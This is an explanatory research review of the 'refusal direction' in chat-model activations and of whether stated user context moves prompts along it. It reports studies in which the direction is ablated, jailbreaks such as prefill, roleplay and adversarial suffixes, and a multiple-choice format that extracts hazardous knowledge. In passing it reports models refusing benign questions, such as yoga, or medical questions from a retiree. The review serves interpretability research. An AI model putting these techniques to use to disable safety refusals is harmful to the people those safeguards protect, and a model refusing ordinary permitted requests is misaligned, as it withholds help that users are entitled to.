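# How stated user context moves activations along the refusal direction in language models

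## What is the refusal direction, and what does projecting a prompt onto it mean?

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to follow instructions and to refuse requests that break the developer's safety policy. It usually refuses to help with fraud, for example. In many chat models, the activations for refused requests differ from those for answered requests along a single measurable direction, which researchers call the refusal direction. Most users also say something about themselves, such as that they are a nurse, a student or a security tester, and the model can't check whether this is true. Such a statement might change the model's answer by moving the request's activations along the refusal direction, or it might work through a quite different mechanism.

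### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the notation of *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), a prompt is a sequence of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$, and each token has its own fixed list of $d$ numbers, called its embedding. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. To generate a reply, it picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation.

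Between the embeddings and the prediction lie the layers, from about twenty in a small model to eighty in a large one. Each token carries a running vector through them, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step from layer $l$ to the next, for the token at position $i$, as

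$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP term (a small neural network) processes each token's vector separately. An activation is the value of this vector for one token at one layer. Because attention can't bring in information from later tokens, a credential can change the activations of the request only if it comes before the request. A credential that comes afterwards can still change the activations of the tokens that follow it.

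The chat template is the fixed text around each message that marks who is speaking. After the user's message, it adds the assistant start, a few tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's. These tokens have no content of their own, but they come after the whole message and immediately before the reply. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) explain in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that researchers look for refusal there because, when a model answers without first reasoning in text, whether it refuses or complies has to be determined by the time it produces its first token.

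### How the direction was found

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), all from before 2025 and with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful instructions from published safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks such as rewriting a sentence. They ran every instruction through the model and recorded the activations at the assistant start.

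They then took a difference in means. For one layer and one token position, let $\mu$ be the average activation over the harmful instructions and $\nu$ the average over the harmless ones. The difference is

$$r = \mu - \nu, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert},$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the same vector scaled to length one. The direction of $r$ gives the line along which the two averages differ, and its length gives how far apart they are.

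This produces one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five tokens in its assistant start, so it has 160 candidates. The team tested each candidate on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation instructions that they had kept out of the averages. Their score was the log-odds that the model's next token would be one that typically opens a refusal, such as the "I" in "I cannot". They chose the candidate whose removal lowered this score most on harmful instructions, considering only candidates that, on harmless instructions, raised the score above even odds when added and barely changed the model's predictions when removed. They also excluded the final layers, because a direction from there might merely block the word "I", and they wanted one that acts before the model chooses its words.

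The selected direction came from the last token of the assistant start in nine of the 13 models and from an earlier token in the other four. The selected layers ranged from about a quarter of the way through the model to a little over three quarters. So "the refusal direction" always means the direction of one model at one layer and position, and a projection of 5 in one model can't be compared with a projection of 5 in another. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) still uses this definition, with 256 instructions of each kind, and fixes a single layer and position in advance for all twelve of its models.

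### Projection, ablation and addition

The projection of an activation $x$ is the length of its component along the direction, which is a dot product:

$$p = \hat{r} \cdot x.$$

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but a two-dimensional example shows how the projection works. Suppose the mean activation is $\mu = (7, 1)$ for harmful instructions and $\nu = (4, -3)$ for harmless ones. Then $r = \mu - \nu = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$. The harmful mean projects to $0.6 \times 7 + 0.8 \times 1 = 5$ and the harmless mean to $0.6 \times 4 - 0.8 \times 3 = 0$.

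Suppose a new request has the activation $(6, 3)$. Its projection is $3.6 + 2.4 = 6$, well into the refused side. If adding a sentence about the user's profession before the request changes the activation to $(5, 0)$, the projection falls to 3, halfway to zero. Context can also change the activation a lot without changing the projection. If the sentence instead changed the activation to $(10, 0)$, the activation would move 5 units, farther than in the first case, but the projection would still be 6 because the movement is at right angles to the refusal direction.

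Ablation removes the component along the direction and leaves the rest:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}.$$

For the activation $(6, 3)$ this means subtracting $6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8)$, which leaves $(2.4, -1.8)$, with a projection of zero. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token, so that the model could never represent the direction at any stage. Addition is simpler:

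$$x' = x + r.$$

Adding $r$ to the harmless average $(4, -3)$ gives the harmful average, $(7, 1)$. The team added $r$ only at the layer it came from. Changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations is the most common form of steering.

The harmless average is exactly zero in the made-up example, and Arditi has remarked that most real harmless prompts also project to approximately zero, while harmful prompts project strongly positive. That would explain why ablation does so little to ordinary requests, since their activations have almost no component along the direction to remove. Subtracting $r$ from every prompt's activations also stops refusal, but it pushes harmless activations far outside their usual range. In Llama-3 8B, the model's prediction error on its own normal replies (cross-entropy loss) rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction.

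It would be a mistake to treat zero as a natural "no refusal" point in every model, however. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that typical activations often lie far from the origin, so a component of zero may be an unusual value rather than an absent one. Ablation made one of their models, a recurrent network from the RWKV family, produce gibberish. When they moved the component to the harmless average instead of to zero, the same model wrote coherent text. Their remedy amounts to measuring from a reference point $v_0$, usually the harmless average:

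$$p_0 = \hat{r} \cdot (x - v_0).$$

The choice of reference point matters for any claim that a prompt has reached the harmless level. It doesn't affect a comparison of the same request with and without a sentence about the user, because subtracting one projection from the other cancels it out.

### What removal and addition did to refusal

In their main test of removal, Arditi and colleagues used the 100 harmful instructions of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark covering ten categories of misuse. They counted the replies that contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot" (the refusal score) and the replies that Llama Guard 2, a separate classifier model, labeled safe (the safety score). Without intervention, the 13 models refused nearly all of the instructions, and ablation reduced refusal across the models. To test addition, they used 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, which the models ordinarily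 answer. With $r$ added, the models refused harmless requests too.

| Test | Instructions | Without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, Llama-3 8B: refusal score | 100 harmful | 95% | 1% |
| Ablation, Llama-3 8B: safety score | 100 harmful | 97% | 15% |
| Addition, 13 models | 100 harmless | models typically answer | models refuse |

Only 1% of replies count as refusals while 15% count as safe because some replies contain neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content. For example, a model whose refusal direction has been removed may respond to a demand for proof that the Earth is flat by explaining that it is round.

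The strength of the effect varied more across models than the headline result suggests. On the validation prompts, adding the direction gave Llama-3 8B an average refusal log-odds of 7.7, which is near certainty, but gave Llama-3 70B only 0.13, barely above even odds. The team also ran models on the HarmBench benchmark with the direction permanently removed, both with and without the developer's default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with its safety-minded system prompt and 79.9% without it. Qwen 7B's rate hardly changed (79.2% with its prompt and 74.8% without), even when it received Llama-2's prompt. HarmBench counts harmful answers, so some of the difference may come from evasive replies rather than refusals. Still, in Llama-2 at least, the system prompt had a large influence on harmful answers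 even after the refusal direction was removed.

The capability results make it unlikely that removing the refusal direction reduced refusals simply by damaging the model, as removing any other direction might. General benchmark scores fell by less than 1% on average, except on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where every edited model lost accuracy. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports a more direct control on newer models. Removing up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of Qwen 3 8B and 14B unchanged, and only the smallest model in that test, Qwen 3 1.7B, became more compliant.

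Other groups have reproduced both effects. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) confirms that adding the difference-in-means direction induces refusal on harmless instructions in all the models it covers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which studies Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, finds that removing the direction lowers refusal and adding it raises refusal. As a check on specificity, it also reports that removing the direction left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged when the model answered hazardous-knowledge questions in multiple-choice form.

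The 2024 result holds less neatly for many newer models, which reason in text before they answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four open reasoning models and found that ablation still increased harmful compliance, but less reliably than in the older models, and it typically lowered scores on ordinary reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30% in relative terms. The decision to refuse also depends partly on the reasoning. When the team sampled several chains of reasoning for each prompt and several answers for each chain, the answers varied much less once the chain was fixed. In one distilled Llama model, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to consistent refusal in one case and consistent compliance in the other. For such models, a projection at the assistant start measures the model's state before it reasons, and the reasoning may still change whether it refuses.

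### What "mediated" means, and what the direction may encode

A mediator is an intermediate step through which a cause produces its effect. Arditi and colleagues claim that a harmful request raises the component along $\hat{r}$, which then causes the refusal. Their two interventions test the second link. The model mostly stops refusing harmful requests when they ablate the direction, and it refuses harmless ones when they add it. On this basis they call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

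That is good evidence that refusal depends on the direction in these models, but weaker evidence about how any particular prompt works. Ablating the direction at every layer and adding it at every token are much less targeted than anything a sentence in a prompt does, and a sentence might reduce refusal in some other way and lower the projection only as a side effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two interventions more cautiously and does not use them "to establish causal mediation". It is one of several later papers that find more than one direction can control refusal.

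Arditi and colleagues say that "refusal direction" is a functional label, and that the vector might represent harm, danger, or nothing that a person could name. Their method can't determine which, because the harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused. The difference between the averages therefore mixes harm with refusal, along with whatever else separates a request for malware from a request to edit a sentence.

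Their further experiments leave it unclear whether the direction represents harm or refusal itself. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Adding the direction may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it may have forced a refusal, which the model then justified with the kind of reason that usually accompanies one. They also found that the direction responds to harmful prompts in base models, which have had no chat training and do not refuse. This suggests that later training connected refusal to a representation that already existed, plausibly one of harm.

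One small test used a version of Llama-3 8B edited so that it could no longer use the refusal direction. Given five requests and asked which ones it should reject, the edited model picked the same three as the original, including one for an incendiary weapon. Its explanations were muddled, and this is a single example, but it fits the idea that a model can still class a request as unacceptable after losing the component that would have made it refuse. Later work also reports a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. A low projection is therefore a sign that the model is less disposed to refuse, but not necessarily that it has come to treat the request as harmless.

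### The person asking and the character answering

Stated user context is anything in the prompt about who is asking or why, such as a credential, a backstory or a trait, that the model cannot verify. It may be true, and the user may not be trying to get around a refusal. A context-based jailbreak is a narrower category, in which a prompt in ordinary language gets a harmful answer by adding a role, a scenario or a justification to the request. An adversarial suffix is instead a string of apparent nonsense found by automated search. Arditi and colleagues saw such a suffix suppress activation along the refusal direction in one small model.

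Such context can act on two things that are easy to confuse. One is the user persona, the model's internal representation of the user. *Who's asking?* (2024) tried to decode this representation into words from a model's activations, and one sample predicted that the users would try to sell something or ask for personal information. The persona can also affect answers to harmless questions. A later paper with the same title, *Who's Asking?* (2025), ran tests on several models, including two Claude models from 2024. It describes a model that correctly answered a factual question about Parkinson's disease when given no information about the user. When the same question came with the information that the user was a retiree, the model treated it as a request for medical advice and declined.

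The other is the assistant persona, the character the model takes on in its replies. A user who asks the model to answer as a weary ship's captain reveals almost nothing about themselves but changes who is speaking. Arditi and colleagues mention a hypothesis that manipulative prompts succeed by altering this character, which would be a different mechanism from persuading the model that the user is trustworthy. Many real prompts set both personas, for example by presenting the user as a physician and the model as a colleague on the same ward. If the projection falls after a prompt like that, we can't tell from the fall alone which persona caused it.

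## How can one measure whether user context moved a prompt along that direction?

The basic measurement runs one request through the model twice, once with the statement about the user and once without it, and subtracts. Let $q$ be the request, $c$ the stated user context, and $x(\cdot)$ the activation at one fixed layer and token position. The shift is

$$\Delta p = \hat{r} \cdot x(c + q) - \hat{r} \cdot x(q).$$

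A negative shift means that the context moved the request toward the side of the requests the model answers.

A raw shift in projection is hard to interpret without knowing how much projections normally vary. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which studies how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, compares projections for the same disclosures with and without clinical guidance in the prompt. It divides each difference by the standard deviation of the projections without guidance. If that standard deviation were 2, a shift of −3 would become −1.5, which can be compared across models. It then applies a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the paired differences fall consistently on one side of zero.

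### The benign control

Even a large and consistent fall may have nothing to do with refusal. Any text placed before a request changes the activations of every later token, and some of that change can lie along $\hat{r}$ by accident. The way to check is to put the same context in front of a matched pair, meaning a harmful request and a benign one of the same topic and form. The numbers in this table are invented:

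| | Harmful request | Benign match | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| With context A | 5 | −2 | 7 |
| With context B | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Context A lowers the harmful request by 3, which looks like a weaker refusal signal. But it lowers the benign request by 3 as well, so the gap stays at 7 and nothing specific to refusal has changed. Context B lowers the harmful request by 5 and leaves the benign one where it was, so the gap falls from 7 to 2. The quantity that separates the two cases is the difference between the shifts:

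$$\Delta p_{\text{harmful}} - \Delta p_{\text{benign}},$$

which is $-3 - (-3) = 0$ for context A and $-5 - 0 = -5$ for context B.

The model's behaviour can change even if the gap doesn't, so a study also needs to count refusals. If later layers triggered a refusal whenever the projection exceeded 6, context A would take the harmful request below that threshold and the model would answer it, even though it still separated harmful from benign requests as well as before.

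Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, build this comparison for prompts that surround a request with a roleplay scenario. For each harmful request they wrote a benign counterpart by hand, keeping the topic, the grammatical form and the requested output. They then express the surviving gap as a fraction of the original one. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the mean harmful activation minus the mean benign activation without the scenario, and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ the same difference with it. Their score is

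$$\rho = \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta} \cdot \mathbf{r}}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert^2}.$$

If the gaps in the table above lay entirely along $\mathbf{r}$, context A would score $7/7 = 1$ and context B would score $2/7 \approx 0.29$. The team computes separate scores for the request and the assistant start because roleplay affected the two differently.

They also compare only pairs whose harmful request the model refuses when given alone, since context can't reverse a refusal that wouldn't have happened. Within those pairs, they separate the requests the model stopped refusing when the scenario was added from those it still refused. This separation is useful because, if the gap shrank equally in both groups, the shrinkage couldn't explain why the model stopped refusing in only one of them.

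A second kind of control keeps the harmful request and replaces the suspicious context with an innocuous one. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) applies this control to the prefill jailbreak, in which an attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply. It measures the projection at the start of the reply along a direction that a classifier learned for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The attack lowered the projection from 2.80 to 0.22, but a completely harmless reply opening, used with the same harmful prompts, lowered it further, to −0.82. The paper concludes that the projection reflected the content of the token at the measured position, and treats the original fall as illustrative only, not as evidence that a harm signal collapsed.

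The equivalent control for user context is an irrelevant statement of about the same length. If "I am a toxicologist" and "I am fond of gardening" lower the projection equally, the drop is not due to the profession.

### Projection or cosine similarity

Some studies report cosine similarity instead of projection. Cosine similarity divides the projection by the length (norm) of the activation:

$$\cos(\hat{r}, x) = \frac{\hat{r} \cdot x}{\lVert x \rVert} = \frac{p}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

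Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a request's activation has length 20 and a projection of 6 onto the refusal direction, so the cosine is 0.30. If a long backstory doubles the activation's length to 40 and leaves the projection at 6, the cosine halves to 0.15, although the activation hasn't moved along that direction. Conversely, if the backstory doubles every component of the activation, the projection rises from 6 to 12 and the cosine stays at 0.30.

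Many models rescale an activation before each layer processes it, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) notes that RMSNorm, a common form of this rescaling, is unaffected by the vector's overall size. This favours cosine similarity as a guide to what the next layer receives. Projection is the better guide to how far the context moved the activation in the residual stream. Reporting both measures, or the projection and the activation's norm, lets readers distinguish a change in the activation's direction from a change in its size.

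### Choices that change the reading

The token position determines what kind of change the projection can detect. The last token of the assistant start is a popular choice, but its closeness to the reply is also a weakness. *COSMIC* (2025), a method for identifying refusal directions, scored candidate directions from the assistant start in Llama 3.1 70B (2024). Scores from the four earlier tokens all peaked between layers 25 and 35, but scores from the last token rose sharply again after that range. This is probably because a change at the last token has an unusually strong effect on the first word of the reply, whether or not it affects the processing that leads to refusal. COSMIC therefore discards last-token directions from layers beyond the typical peak of the other tokens.

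Late layers raise the same concern, which is why Arditi and colleagues excluded the final ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* examined a late-layer direction in Qwen3-1.7B that separates wrong answers from admissions of not knowing. The ten vocabulary items most closely associated with it were all versions of "as", the word that usually begins the model's admissions. The paper did not test whether this direction coincides with the safety-refusal direction, but it shows that a direction that seems to represent a decision can mostly represent an opening word. If a user's stated credential makes a model begin with a professional greeting, the greeting alone could lower the projection at a late layer.

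A researcher who measures the shift at every layer and reports the largest fall will find some fall by chance, so they have to fix the layer beforehand or choose it using separate prompts. Even then, the result describes only the model tested. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* trained 150 small models and compared which jailbreak prompts each one failed to refuse. Two copies built on the same pretraining run agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.984). When the pretraining data stayed the same and only the random seed changed, the correlation fell to 0.811. These correlations are for refusals, not projections, but they give little reason to expect a shift found in one checkpoint to carry over exactly to another.

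Prompt length complicates the comparison because added context moves every later token to a higher position number. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) pairs a 166-token prompt with a 142-token prompt that lacks a 24-token section stating a time horizon. Token 120 is different text in each, so the paper aligns the prompts by their section headings. For user context, it is usually enough to count positions backward from the end of the prompt or to align the prompts at the start of the assistant's turn. Averaging over the whole prompt would be worse, because the average with context would include the tokens that state the user's credential.

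The system message has to stay constant as well. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) extracted its refusal direction from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, all under one generic system message describing a helpful assistant. If a researcher replaced that message with a credential, the comparison would mix the effect of adding the credential with the effect of removing the default instruction.

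As with those 900 prompts, researchers usually extract the direction from plain requests and then apply it to requests with a backstory. This is a problem because the direction can reflect the topics of the plain requests as well as their harm. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared the difference in means with a trained classifier for a different behavior, admitting ignorance, and found that the difference in means included topical content that the classifier's direction did not. A sentence about working in a pharmacy might therefore shift a request about drugs along the topical part of the direction.

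Context can also rotate the difference between harmful and benign requests without shrinking it. Suppose the difference vector is $(7, 0)$ without context and $(2, 6.7)$ with it. Its length is about 7 in both cases, so the model separates the two requests as strongly as before. But the gap along the original direction has fallen from 7 to 2, as with context B above. One can distinguish rotation from a loss of separation by putting the same context in front of many harmful and benign requests, extracting the direction again from those prompts, and comparing it with the original direction.

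### A shift caused by answer format

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* shows how much these choices matter, although its prompts include no user context. It investigates why models that refuse a dangerous question will often answer it in multiple-choice form. The study uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of 3,668 four-option questions that experts wrote to measure hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The team made an open-ended version by deleting the options and rewording the 830 questions that depended on them, while keeping the hazardous subject matter the same.

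They sampled ten open-ended answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and eight from Qwen3-8B (2025). They grouped the Llama questions by how often the model refused them: never, up to half the time, or more than half the time. The models refused almost none of these questions in multiple-choice form, even those they usually refused when open-ended. Accuracy was about the same in all the groups, so the models were using knowledge they would otherwise have declined to state.

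For the internal measurement, the team took a difference in means between prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, using a separate set of safety questions. They then computed cosine similarities. In Llama-3.1-8B, at the layer where the direction was clearest, the values were:

| Prompts | Cosine similarity with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Benign reference | about 0.03 |
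| Hazardous questions, multiple choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| The same questions, open-ended, usually refused | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Harmful reference | about 0.34 |

Changing the format from open-ended to multiple-choice cut the cosine to about a third of its value, close to the benign reference. Cosine divides by the activation's norm, so a larger norm could explain some of the drop. To explain all of it, the multiple-choice activations would need about three times the norm of the open-ended ones at the same template token, which seems unlikely.

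The benign reference is a single value, so we can't use it to tell whether benign questions also shift when they become multiple-choice items. The study's never-refused questions are a partial substitute, although they too came from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Among open-ended questions, the cosine rose with how often the model refused them. In multiple-choice form, that ordering disappeared and all the groups were near the benign reference, so the gap between often-refused and never-refused questions closed, as in context B.

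In the main comparison, the multiple-choice and open-ended prompts differed in more than the answer options. The multiple-choice prompts cast the model as an exam assistant and told it to output only a letter, while the open-ended prompts cast it as a knowledgeable assistant. To find out which difference mattered, the team took 154 questions that Llama usually refused when open-ended but answered correctly as multiple-choice items, and measured the probability that its next token would be "I", the word that opened 99.5% of its refusals. With the options visible but no instruction about the answer, this probability was about 0.5. With a sentence presenting the item as a multiple-choice question, it was between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding the instruction to output only a letter reduced it to about 0.05. The effect was the same whether the instruction was in the system message or the user's turn,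 and it held across three wordings and in Qwen.

So an instruction about the format of the answer was enough to suppress the refusal word. But that last experiment measured output probabilities, not projections, so it is only a reasonable guess that the same instruction causes the fall in cosine.

There is some causal evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing. Attention heads carry information between tokens, and disabling the ones in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised that of the refusal word from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling the same number of random heads in those layers changed little. In Qwen, the refusal word did not return. The cosine result was also weak there, with both formats near zero and only 67 refused questions to compare, so the paper calls it suggestive.

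A prompt that introduces the user as a doctor and also requests a one-line dosage, a code or a completed form changes the answer format along with the user's stated identity. Unless the version without the credential includes the same request, researchers may attribute to the credential a fall along the refusal direction that the format caused.

### Which direction to measure along

All of this assumes a single refusal direction to project onto. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* disputes that, using Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models from 2024. It goes beyond averaging activations and uses optimisation to search for any direction with two properties: adding more of it steadily raises the probability of refusal, and removing it makes the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

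They found whole families of such directions. For $N$ mutually perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, they define a cone as every combination with non-negative weights,

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\},$$

and they look for cones in which every direction has both properties. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions. The higher-dimensional cones contained more directions that worked poorly, and quality declined faster in smaller models.

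Perpendicular directions might still reflect the same mechanism. Removing one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers mix them. Removing a direction perpendicular to the difference in means also weakened the difference-in-means component in later layers, and the reverse held too. The paper therefore defines a stricter test, representational independence, under which removing either direction must leave the other's cosine similarity with the activation unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed this test and still weakened refusal far more than random ones did when removed. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together weakened refusal more than removing one, which suggests that they capture separate parts of refusal.

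An intervention can produce activations that no text would, so it doesn't show whether prompts ever use these extra directions. Adversarial suffixes trained with an explicit incentive to suppress one of the independent directions did suppress it, and they got past refusal 36% of the time. Text can therefore move activations along at least one direction that the standard measurement ignores. But because the suffixes were optimized to suppress that direction, this result is only weak evidence about whether an ordinary sentence about the user would do the same.

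If refusal depends on several directions, a projection onto one of them can overstate or understate the effect of context. In another invented example, a request without context has projections of 6, 4 and 4 onto three perpendicular refusal directions, and we measure only the first. The length of the component in all three directions together is $\sqrt{6^2 + 4^2 + 4^2} \approx 8.2$.

| | Projections | Change along the first | Total | Change in the total |
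|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 6, 4, 4 | | 8.2 | |
| With context C | 2, 4, 4 | −67% | 6 | −27% |
| With context D | 6, 0, 0 | 0% | 6 | −27% |

Contexts C and D lower the total by the same amount, but the single measurement overstates the effect of C and misses the effect of D completely. The total is a crude summary because it treats the three directions as equally important to the model's behaviour, and they may not be.

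The choice also depends on which kind of refusal the context affects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* extracted a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models from 2023 and 2024. These kinds include refusals to help with crime, write hate speech or give unqualified professional advice, and replies to requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions extracted from different prompts of the same kind had average similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between kinds.

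If two refusal directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a fall of 4 purely along one appears as a fall of only 2 along the other. A medical credential might affect a model's refusal to give professional advice more than its refusal to assist a crime, in which case measuring along a general safety direction would show only part of the change.

In this study, adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse far more, for benign requests as much as harmful ones. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate above 90% for both. But removing a single direction was much less effective. The next table gives the share of previously refused harmful prompts that the models stopped refusing.

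| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one kind of refusal (range over 11) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.0–14.1% |
| From a mixture of all 11 | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The general safety direction accounts for only 1.8% in Gemma, but the paper's text describes refusals of safety-related prompts as collapsing when that direction is removed. It isn't obvious how the two fit together, so some caution is warranted. Still, the success of the mixture suggests that the different refusals share a large common component, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise works with a common refusal direction and a separate one specific to refusals for lack of knowledge. A direction extracted from many kinds of refusal is therefore probably a better measure than one extracted from a single kind.

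Some components of the refusal direction may affect how a model refuses more than whether it refuses. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of Gemma 2 9B into components aligned with categories of request. When the model declined to reveal its instructions, adding one of these components changed its stated reason from confidentiality to harm. In other examples, adding the same component turned a plain description of the model into a refusal. If context shifts a prompt along such a component, the model may refuse just as often but in different words.

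The evidence for a single direction is strongest for safety refusals. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions needed to control refusal reliably, both by adding them and by removing them. Control should improve with each direction up to that number and then level off. The researchers tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in two 2024 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and counted a success only if the reply stayed coherent.

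One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and adding more directions helped little. This is compatible with the cones, because one direction can be enough even if several others would also work. The team did find that different extraction methods gave different directions with similar effects.

They also studied what they call refusal in general contexts, in which an instruction tells the model to refuse everything and the model declines a harmless question. Removing even five directions did not stop these refusals in Llama, and it damaged the replies in Qwen. Removing the directions for safety refusals also barely affected these general refusals.

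Part of that contrast may come from the method. The team extracted the safety directions from harmful and harmless prompts, but the general ones from completed refusals and completed answers, so the general directions describe the model after it has replied. The method is less likely to explain why the safety directions failed to stop general refusals, since they did work on harmful requests. If a model declines because of an operator's instructions rather than harm in the request, its projection onto the safety-refusal direction may hardly change when it refuses, or when it stops refusing after the user offers a credential.

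## Do statements about the user shift refusal, and do their vectors align with it?

Most of the direct evidence concerns the user's character rather than their credentials. *Who's Asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues at Google Research, 2024) tested whether a model refuses less often when the user seems curious, altruistic or law-abiding. It appears to be the first study to compare a model's representation of its user with a representation of refusal. Its main model was Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model that is now several generations old.

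### The requests, the personas and the two treatments

The team started from AdvBench, a collection of about 500 plainly harmful requests. Their models refused all of them, so the team had another language model rewrite each request to make the harm less obvious while still asking for the same thing. They set aside 100 rewritten requests for testing. With nothing added to the prompt, Llama 2 answered 39% of these.

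An "answer" is any reply that a separate rating model judged to begin answering or to show willingness to answer. Human raters making a similar judgment agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.415 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Including the rating model lowered alpha to 0.378. An answer was not necessarily dangerous, since one request was for a blog post about the benefits of a restrictive diet. About ten requests had become inoffensive when they were rewritten, and the team kept them as a control. Llama 2 answered all the inoffensive requests and about 30% of the others.

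The team tested five personas it calls prosocial (curious, altruistic, power-avoidant, law-abiding and in favour of AI) and their five antisocial opposites, with a person who prefers coffee to tea as a neutral baseline. It also tested personas defined by gender, ethnicity, religion or political loyalty, but none defined by profession.

For each persona, a language model wrote about 100 first-person statements, such as "I value intellectual integrity." In the first treatment, the researchers put all the statements before the request, so the stated user context was much longer than the single sentence a real user might write.

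The second treatment was steering. The researchers turned each statement into a yes-or-no question about the user and ran it through the model twice, once with each answer filled in. They then averaged the differences between the activations at the answer token. If $s_i$ is the $i$-th question, the persona's vector at a given layer is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[x(s_i, \text{yes}) - x(s_i, \text{no})\big].$$

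Adding $v$ to the activations of a harmful request steers the model toward the persona, and subtracting it does the opposite. To check that the vectors affected the user persona, the team had the model complete a sentence about whether the user had the trait. Adding a vector generally made "true" more likely relative to "false", and subtracting it made "true" less likely.

### What stating a persona did

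The table gives the percentage of the 100 requests that Llama 2 answered, compared with a baseline of 39%. The last two rows cover statements and vectors about refusing or agreeing to respond, rather than about the user.

| | Stated in the prompt | Steered toward | Steered away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 46 | 39 | 34 |
| Altruistic | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Power-avoidant | 39 | 41 | 35 |
| Law-abiding | 35 | 38 | 34 |
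| In favour of AI | 30 | 36 | 39 |
| Close-minded | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| Selfish | 27 | 23 | 53 |
| Power-seeking | 26 | 30 | 42 |
| Unlawful | 13 | 32 | 48 |
| Against AI | 25 | 36 | 40 |
| Prefers coffee | 42 | 45 | 40 |
| Refusal | 25 | 32 | 42 |
| Fulfilment | 38 | 39 | 33 |

Stating any of the five antisocial personas in the prompt lowered the response rate. Of the prosocial personas, only "curious" raised it, an increase the team calls significant. Saying that the user was altruistic barely changed the rate, and saying that the user was law-abiding or in favour of AI lowered it. The researchers speculate that the model discounts users' claims about their good qualities more than claims about their bad ones.

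The coffee persona serves as an irrelevant control, and it raised the answer rate to 42%. Statements about curiosity led to only four more answers out of 100 than statements about coffee, which is too few to be confident that curiosity made the difference. The answer rates for the antisocial personas are 14 to 29 points below the coffee persona's, so the evidence that a stated trait can increase refusal is much stronger than the evidence that it can reduce it.

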